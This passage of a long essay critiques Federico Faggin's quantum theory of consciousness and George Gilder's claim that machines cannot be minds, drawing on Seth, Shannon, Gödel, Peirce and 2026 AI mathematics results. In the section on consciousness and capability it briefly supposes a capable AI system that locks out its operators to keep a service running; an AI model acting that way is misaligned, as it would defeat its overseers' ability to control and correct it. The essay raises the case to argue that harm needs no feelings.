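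Quantum physics is also not needed to explain why people experience more than they can report. According to figures D'Ariano and Faggin quote, about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, 6 million leave it and 10,000 reach one layer of the visual cortex. A classical system that discarded this much information would also be unable to report most of what it had received.

If privacy doesn't require quantum information, we can't conclude that a computer lacks experience just because engineers can copy its memory. It may still lack experience, but showing that would require another argument.

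### Free will and random outcomes

D'Ariano and Faggin identify free will with the outcome that occurs when a conscious system's quantum information becomes classical. They call a will free if no amount of knowledge would let an outsider predict it. On the usual interpretation of quantum theory, the outcome of a measurement meets this condition, unlike a coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's speed and spin could predict. In the physicist David Bohm's version of the theory, however, hidden particle positions settle each outcome in advance. In an interview with the website Thought Economics, Faggin said that what looks like randomness from outside "is actually a decision".

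But an unpredictable event need not be a decision. By this definition, the clicks of a Geiger counter next to a lump of uranium would count as free. Quantum theory also fixes the odds. A long series of qubits at 60 degrees will give 0 about three quarters of the time, so a will that consists of those outcomes can't choose to give 1 every time. D'Ariano and Faggin let past experience influence the odds, because it helps shape the present state, but once that state has set the odds, only their postulate distinguishes a choice from a chance outcome.

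Random outcomes also don't let a system solve problems that computers can't. Suppose a procedure uses 20 random bits and gives the right answer two thirds of the time. An ordinary computer can try all 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, and take the majority answer, though using randomness can save time. Guessing doesn't help with problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, because the chance of guessing even 100 yes-or-no answers correctly is less than one in 10³⁰.

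D'Ariano and Faggin say that a computer with a few gigabytes of memory could simulate the conscious process they describe, for a dozen qubits, by multiplying matrices. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), notes that digital machines can reproduce the statistics of a random process, though not each particular outcome. Such a simulation would solve problems as well as the original, though Faggin holds that it would feel nothing.

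He contrasts human choice with a chatbot, which uses a pseudorandom generator to pick among likely next words. An engineer could replace that generator with a device that measures quantum events. The words would then be unpredictable in the sense the theory requires, but the chatbot would write no better and have no more will. Faggin could reply that the machine still doesn't understand what it writes. In that case, understanding makes a choice free, and unpredictability contributes very little. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Faggin's, that even a deterministic robot could rightly believe it has free will, because computation takes time.

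### Would a quantum computer be conscious?

The argument against digital computers doesn't cover quantum computers, which store information in qubits. Faggin told Thought Economics that a fleeting consciousness exists while a quantum computer's state remains pure. He attributes this consciousness to the underlying quantum field, not to the hardware, and says the machine has no free will because engineers control every variable. On the Lumafield podcast he described quantum computers as deterministic machines that can only do what ordinary computers do, but faster.

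Faggin's argument fits badly with the theory he published with D'Ariano. Engineers control the operations in a quantum computer, but in general they can't control the result of the final measurement, and the theory identifies free will with such results. D'Ariano and Faggin define a mind as a composite system in a pure state that undergoes a pure transformation and contains no smaller system of the same kind. A well-isolated quantum computer could meet that definition. Faggin also says that a machine would become conscious if a quantum field could control it directly, so he doesn't rule out conscious machines entirely.

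### The brain and the proposed tests

Brains may fit the definition less well than quantum computers do. When a stray molecule or photon strikes a quantum system, the two usually become entangled, and the system no longer has a pure state of its own. Many quantum computers work near absolute zero to delay this process, called decoherence, but a brain is warm and wet.

The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in nerve cells would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Defenders of a different quantum theory of mind, proposed by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, recalculated the figure for protein tubes inside the cells and got between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. D'Ariano and Faggin need superpositions to last about one second, 10,000 times the longest of these estimates, because they think a quantum buffer gathers an experience over that time.

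Faggin answers that the mind is in a quantum field, not in the brain. He says this field belongs to a deeper reality beyond space and time, and he compares the body to a sophisticated drone. Decoherence in the brain then wouldn't affect the mind. But the field still has to steer the brain somehow, and Faggin says people don't yet understand how living cells use quantum information. He has also moved away from the 2020 theory, which allowed that experimenters might locate the conscious systems in patterns of nerve activity.

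D'Ariano and Faggin proposed tests but reported no results. One would look for correlations that no signal between two places in the brain could have produced. If the places were 3 centimetres apart, the measurements would have to be within a tenth of a nanosecond of each other, an interval about ten million times shorter than a nerve pulse. Another would look for experiences that exclude each other as certain quantum measurements do. Their example is the Magic Eye picture, in which a hidden shape appears hollow or raised depending on how the viewer's eyes converge. Showing that the two views never occur together would not be enough, because an ordinary switch can't be up and down at once either.

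They also suggest using memory experiments to estimate *d*, the size of the conscious system, but that calculation assumes the theory is true. Faggin told Gault and Clark that nobody could prove the assumptions directly and that experiments could test only their consequences. Success in either of the first two tests would show that the brain uses quantum states, but not that those states are experiences.

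### Robinson's review

Frank Robinson calls the theory "complete nonsense" in *Irreducible by Federico Faggin*, a 2025 review for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He suggests that Faggin's own neurons produced the light at Lake Tahoe. Robinson says science doesn't yet know how the brain generates experience, but neurons offer at least a possible basis for an explanation, whereas nobody can explain how the universe could have been conscious from the start. He adds that Faggin never accounts for the existence of "seities", Faggin's word for conscious selves.

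The complaint about seities is weak, because every theory starts from something it doesn't explain. Robinson's appeal to simplicity is stronger. Anaesthetics, alcohol and brain injuries alter experience in regular ways, as one would expect if the brain produces it. Faggin can say they damage the instrument through which the field acts, but this explanation adds an unseen operator without predicting anything new.

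In reply to people who expect experience to emerge from neurons, Faggin told Lumafield that emergent properties in physics always come from quantum effects, as when an electron and a proton form a hydrogen atom. That claim is too strong, because a traffic jam can move backwards while every car in it moves forwards, and no quantum effect explains the difference. Even if he were right, neurons also depend on quantum chemistry, so his claim wouldn't rule out experience emerging in a brain. Some readers have been much more receptive than Robinson. Richard Gault calls the book "a tour de force" in *Irreducible*, a review for the magazine that had published his interview with Faggin.

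### Seth's argument from life

One can doubt that computers can be conscious without accepting Faggin's metaphysics. Seth does so in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a January 2026 essay arguing that consciousness probably depends on life. A program does the same thing on any suitable computer, but a brain doesn't divide into software and hardware. Some neurons, for instance, apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. An algorithm also stays the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years, while a living body must keep working continuously to avoid decay. Gardels's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes a passage in which Seth connects emotion, mood and the basic feeling of being alive with the brain's regulation of the body. Seth's evidence comes from biology, and his argument doesn't require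 lasting quantum states or a mind outside space and time. He also claims less than Faggin. He says his arguments don't disprove the view that computation is enough for consciousness, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. The main gap in his argument is that showing brains differ from computers doesn't show that those differences matter for experience. Johannes Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

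## Gilder's argument that machines cannot be minds

Like Faggin, Gilder concludes that machines cannot be minds, but he argues mainly from information theory, mathematical logic and the theory of signs. He made his case in *Life After Google* (2018) and *Gaming AI* (2020). In a 2018 interview for the Hoover Institution, Peter Robinson asked him whether machines would simply never be smart enough or whether a machine mind was impossible in principle. Gilder answered that it was impossible in principle. "Machines do not essentially think," he said. "They don't know anything." He called them systems of gates, made of dumb components.

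The point about components proves little, because a single nerve cell doesn't know anything either. If a brain can know things that its cells don't, Gilder needs to explain why a computer can't know things that its logic gates don't.

### Information as surprise

"Machines can't be minds," Gilder told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018, in an interview quoted by Econlib. "Information theory shows that." Claude Shannon, who founded the theory in 1948, measured the information in a message by how unexpected it is. Gilder argues that machines can't create, because creativity always comes as a surprise and a surprise in a machine is a breakdown.

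In Shannon's theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. The average for a source of messages is its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 gives only about 0.08 bits, because the result is almost always heads. The formula has no term for meaning, value or minds, so a page of random letters has more entropy than a page of Shakespeare.

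Gilder knows that randomness is a problem for his argument. He told the Hoover Institution that Google's engineers fake creativity by adding randomness to their machines, and that "randomness is minus information". This is true of a telephone line, where noise reduces what the listener can learn about the speaker's words. But Shannon's theory doesn't distinguish valuable surprises from worthless ones. That requires a further test, which a program can apply, for instance by generating many candidates at random and keeping those that score best.

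In 2018 an Econlib reader raised Go as an objection to Gilder, arguing that the program AlphaGo had won through experience and not through hard-wired rules. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, improved by playing against itself and learning from the results. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000, which is about 13 bits of surprise. Some commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Its makers had not programmed the move or foreseen it.

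Gilder could make a stronger argument from the work of Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician he often cites. Chaitin helped found algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion digits of pi look like a trillion surprises, but a short program prints them all, so by this measure they contain very little information. In general, if *K* is this measure,

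*K*(output) ≤ *K*(program) + *K*(input) + a small constant.

Gilder could say that somebody must have put in whatever comes out of a deterministic machine. But by that measure, human mathematicians contribute almost nothing either. A proof adds almost no information to its theorem, because a short program given the theorem can try every possible proof in order of length until it finds one. Yet finding a proof can take a brilliant person years. Computers also receive new information from data, users and instruments, much as people do from their senses.

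### Gödel and the oracle

Gilder told the Hoover Institution that people who fear AI "forgot Gödel". The logician Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in 1930. It applies to any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. Such a system contains a statement that it can neither prove nor refute. Gilder applies the theorem to "any logical system whatsoever", which is too broad. For example, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete.

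Gilder infers that a computer always depends on something outside itself, which he calls an oracle, a term from the computing pioneer Alan Turing. But Turing's oracle was an imaginary device that could answer questions no program can. Ordinary computers don't use one, and programmers aren't oracles in this sense. Programs do have outside causes, but so do brains, which depend on genes and upbringing.

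The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have made a more careful argument from Gödel. They say a person can see that the unprovable statement is true, and so can outdo any given machine. But to see this, the person has to assume that the system is consistent, and the machine can also prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent. To do better than the machine, people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and it is hard to see how they could.

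In *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a hostile review of *Life After Google*, David Gerard says Gödel, Turing and Shannon proved nothing like what Gilder claims. He quotes the logician Torkel Franzén, who pointed out that human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference for Gödel's theorem to apply to. Gerard respects Gilder's knowledge of technology and his record as a forecaster, but thinks religion drives his argument about minds.

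Gerard also quotes Gilder's claim that consciousness depends on faith, meaning the ability to act without full knowledge, and the sentence that follows: "A machine by definition lacks consciousness." He objects that Gilder has defined consciousness as whatever machines can't have. The criticism is fair, and the definition doesn't exclude machines, since a poker program acts without full knowledge in every hand.

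Gerard is less fair about information theory. He tells readers that Gilder uses the term to mean a creationist version developed at the Discovery Institute, but Gilder took the link between information and surprise from Shannon. Gilder's mistake is to treat surprise as the mark of a mind. His religion may explain why he finds the conclusion attractive, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

### Symbols and their interpreters

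In *Gaming AI*, Gilder draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a sign involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for and an "interpretant" that connects them. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* gives the example of a person who looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12". The number refers to the eggs only because someone interprets it that way. Gilder says that AI has the signs and the objects but leaves out the interpreter, so the gap between map and territory "fills up with noise", such as hidden assumptions and bias.

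Gilder explains computers' victories at Go and chess the same way. In a podcast quoted in Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020), he said the symbols and the objects in a game are the same thing. A Go stone doesn't stand for anything beyond the board, so a fast enough computer can win without interpreting anything. Outside games, he said, human minds have to apply the symbols to reality.

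Peirce generally used "interpretant" for the effect a sign produces, such as a further thought or an action, rather than for the person who reads it. Machines can produce such effects. A driverless car classifies a shape as a pedestrian and brakes without anyone interpreting the classification. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and laboratories can check its predictions against real proteins. In both cases the map differs from the territory, but the machine still gets useful results.

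Gilder could reply that none of this is real meaning unless someone experiences it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1980. He imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but his argument concerns understanding. He assumed that the person's answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's.

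If every physical system needs an interpreter outside it, then so does the brain. Gilder accepts this because he thinks the mind is more than the brain, but that is the point he and the materialists dispute. The Independent Institute's reviewer of *Gaming AI* also sees this as the crux, reasoning that if human minds are the product of material forces, machine minds are possible in principle, even if nobody can build one yet. The reviewer sympathises with Gilder but complains that "The nail is rarely driven home" because he raises deep topics in one sentence and drops them in the next.

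### The brain and the internet

In another 2020 podcast, quoted in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* (2020), Gilder said that a map of all the connections in one human brain would take up about a zettabyte, or 10²¹ bytes, and that the same had been true of the whole internet until a couple of years earlier. Yet a brain runs on 12 to 14 watts, while the internet needs billions of watts.

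The match between the two figures is less impressive than it sounds. A zettabyte is roughly the space needed to store detailed microscope images of a whole brain. A list of the brain's connections would need only about 10¹⁶ bytes, a hundred-thousandth of a zettabyte. This assumes Mead's estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses and ten bytes for each, enough to identify the two cells it joins and record its rough strength. According to the Independent Institute's reviewer, the internet's zettabyte was also the amount of data on it rather than a count of connections.

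Computers do use more energy than brains, which makes them expensive to run, but an expensive machine can still do the job. Gilder told the Hoover Institution that the chess champion Garry Kasparov used 12 to 14 watts against a computer using "essentially gigawatts" from cloud data centres. In fact, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a single supercomputer. A gigawatt would power about 77 million brains at 13 watts each, but a data centre can also serve millions of people at once.

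Gilder also expects computers to become much more compact. At COSM in November 2025, according to Mind Matters News, he predicted that wafer-scale computing would affect the economy as much as the smartphone did. This technique uses a whole disc of silicon as one processor instead of cutting it into chips. In his welcome note for COSM that year, he looked forward to data centres "reduced to a single wafer". Such progress could weaken any argument that uses the energy gap to deny that machines can be minds.

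### COSM's debate on whether humans are machines

COSM held a dinner debate on 19 November 2025 between the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, who believes in an immortal soul, and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who doesn't. Mind Matters' *Are Human Beings Machines?* (2025) summarises both sides. Egnor described a girl who was born without most of her brain but was fully conscious. He said that epileptic seizures can cause movements, sensations, memories and emotions but have never been reported to cause a rational thought. He also cited conjoined twins who share parts of a brain but must each learn the alphabet separately, and near-death experiences in which people see things that turn out to be true.

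Shermer called humans evolved biological machines. He said that nobody asks where a heart went when it stops beating, and that the same is true of the brain. He argued that "soul" explains nothing unless someone can say how a soul works, just as "vital force" once stood in for an explanation of how the body works.

Egnor's cases support his view less than he thinks. The girl's case suggests that consciousness needs less of the brain than his textbooks said, but she still had part of her brain. Neurons fire in a disorderly way during a seizure, so a materialist wouldn't expect one to produce a chain of reasoning. The reports of accurate perception near death would be stronger evidence if investigators could confirm them under controlled conditions.

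When invited to comment, Gilder said he was amazed at the depth of "the materialist superstition" and called it "a kind of a derangement that incapacitates scientific exploration". He said determinist materialism can't explain quantum theory or conscious experience. But materialists don't have to be determinists and can accept quantum theory. The debate was also about human souls, and even if Egnor were right about them, he would need a further argument to show that no machine could have a mind.

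### What Gilder takes from Faggin and Mead

Gilder is not known to have cited Faggin's theory of consciousness, though he may have done so in a book, a newsletter or a talk. The closest known passage is in *Is AI Sentient?*, an invitation to COSM 2022. In it, Gilder (2022) asked whether AI would ever achieve consciousness and promised an appearance by Blake Lemoine, the engineer who said that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Two paragraphs later he named Mead and Faggin, but only as winners of the Kyoto Prize.

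The conference also kept the two subjects apart. Mind Matters reports that Lemoine debated machine sentience with the computer scientists Robert Marks and George Montañez on a morning panel. Faggin's interview that evening was about his career. Gilder has given Faggin a platform and praised his engineering, but that isn't evidence that he accepts Faggin's theory.

Faggin's support wouldn't help Gilder much anyway. A chip designer can say with authority that a processor contains only transistors and wires, but that doesn't tell us whether transistors and wires can produce experience. Similarly, a neurosurgeon's knowledge of nerve cells doesn't tell us whether brains can produce it.

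The two men's arguments also differ so much that either could fail without affecting the other. Proof that the brain makes no use of quantum states would cast serious doubt on Faggin's published theory but would not weaken Gilder's argument from Gödel. They conflict on two points. Gilder relies on Shannon's definition of information, whereas Faggin told Thought Economics that this definition covers only the probability of symbols and leaves out their meaning, which is what matters to conscious beings. Gilder also argues in *Gaming AI* that quantum computers still need an outside observer, while Faggin allows them a fleeting consciousness of their own.

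Gilder and Faggin both put mind before matter, but they conceive of mind differently. In *Life After Google*, Gilder describes a higher consciousness, which people call God, that gives human creators the room to originate surprising things. He said in 2020 that humans are "created in the image of their Creator". Faggin thinks consciousness is much more widespread. HowTheLightGetsIn's *consciousness panpsychism and quantum information*, the notice for one of his talks, says he believes that quantum fields are conscious, have free will and want to know themselves. In his own account, Faggin hopes his view will "legitimize a profound spirituality", but it doesn't require a creator separate from the universe. It also fits poorly with the Discovery Institute's human exceptionalism, since many things besides humans would be conscious.

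Mead supports Gilder's argument even less. His work backs up the point about energy, and he shares Gilder's enthusiasm for analog chips. But he thinks electronics could in principle do everything the nervous system does, which contradicts Gilder's claim that human minds have abilities no machine could match.

### Consciousness and capability

Gilder uses his argument to dismiss fears of superintelligence. When Robinson quoted Henry Kissinger's warning about a world relying on machines "ungoverned by ethical or philosophical norms", Gilder replied that AI is still a tool. In 2020 he said AI "doesn't begin to threaten human minds" or even jobs.

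But these fears concern what machines can do, and a machine doesn't need feelings to do harm. A computer worm can shut down a hospital without experiencing anything. A more capable system, instructed to keep a service running, might work out that locking out its operators would help. It would have to predict the results of its actions and choose between them, but it wouldn't have to feel any desire for power. A machine that felt nothing would also have no sympathy for the people it harmed, which makes Kissinger's worry more serious. Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?* likewise separates the question of whether machines will reach general intelligence from the question of whether it would feel like anything to be one.

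"Thinking doesn't produce consciousness," Gilder told the Hoover Institution. "Consciousness produces thinking." If thinking requires consciousness, an unconscious machine will always lack some abilities that people have. This premise makes his position testable. Whenever a machine does something that he says requires thought, he must accept that the machine is conscious, give up the premise or say that the task didn't require thought after all.

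His forecasts have already had trouble with this test. In 2020 he said that AI was in an "Indian summer", a warm spell before another winter of failure, and that every computer is limited to specific applications. ChatGPT appeared two years later, and a single language model can now write programs, translate and tutor. Gilder was still confident in 2023, when he said ChatGPT was "not fundamentally creative" in an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Gilder* (2023). He called it "a consensus engine", meaning that it finds patterns in the past and projects them into the future.

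### The mathematics results of 2026

In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A consensus engine could not have found the proof by repeating what people had already written, since nobody had written one. It was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

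Gilder's best reply is the one he gave about Go. Pure mathematics consists of symbols with fixed rules, so the map is the territory and a computer can check its own work. People chose the axioms, built the systems and decided which problems mattered. On this view, Bernhard Riemann's creative act was to see that the question was worth asking.

This reply has some force, because success at proving theorems doesn't guarantee success in business or politics, where no program can check the answer, and doesn't show that the machine feels anything. But Gilder can't easily combine the reply with his argument from Gödel, which treats mathematics as the place where machines reach their limits and need human creativity. He would also have to say that a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis without help would not have been creative.

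Gilder could narrow his claim further and say that only asking new questions counts as creative. That would be much narrower than his 2018 claim, and it might still be disproved by a machine. COSM's agenda for November 2026 listed a talk by Gilder called "Reality Check: Beyond Chips" and, the next day, a panel on the question "Is Human Creativity Irreplaceable?"
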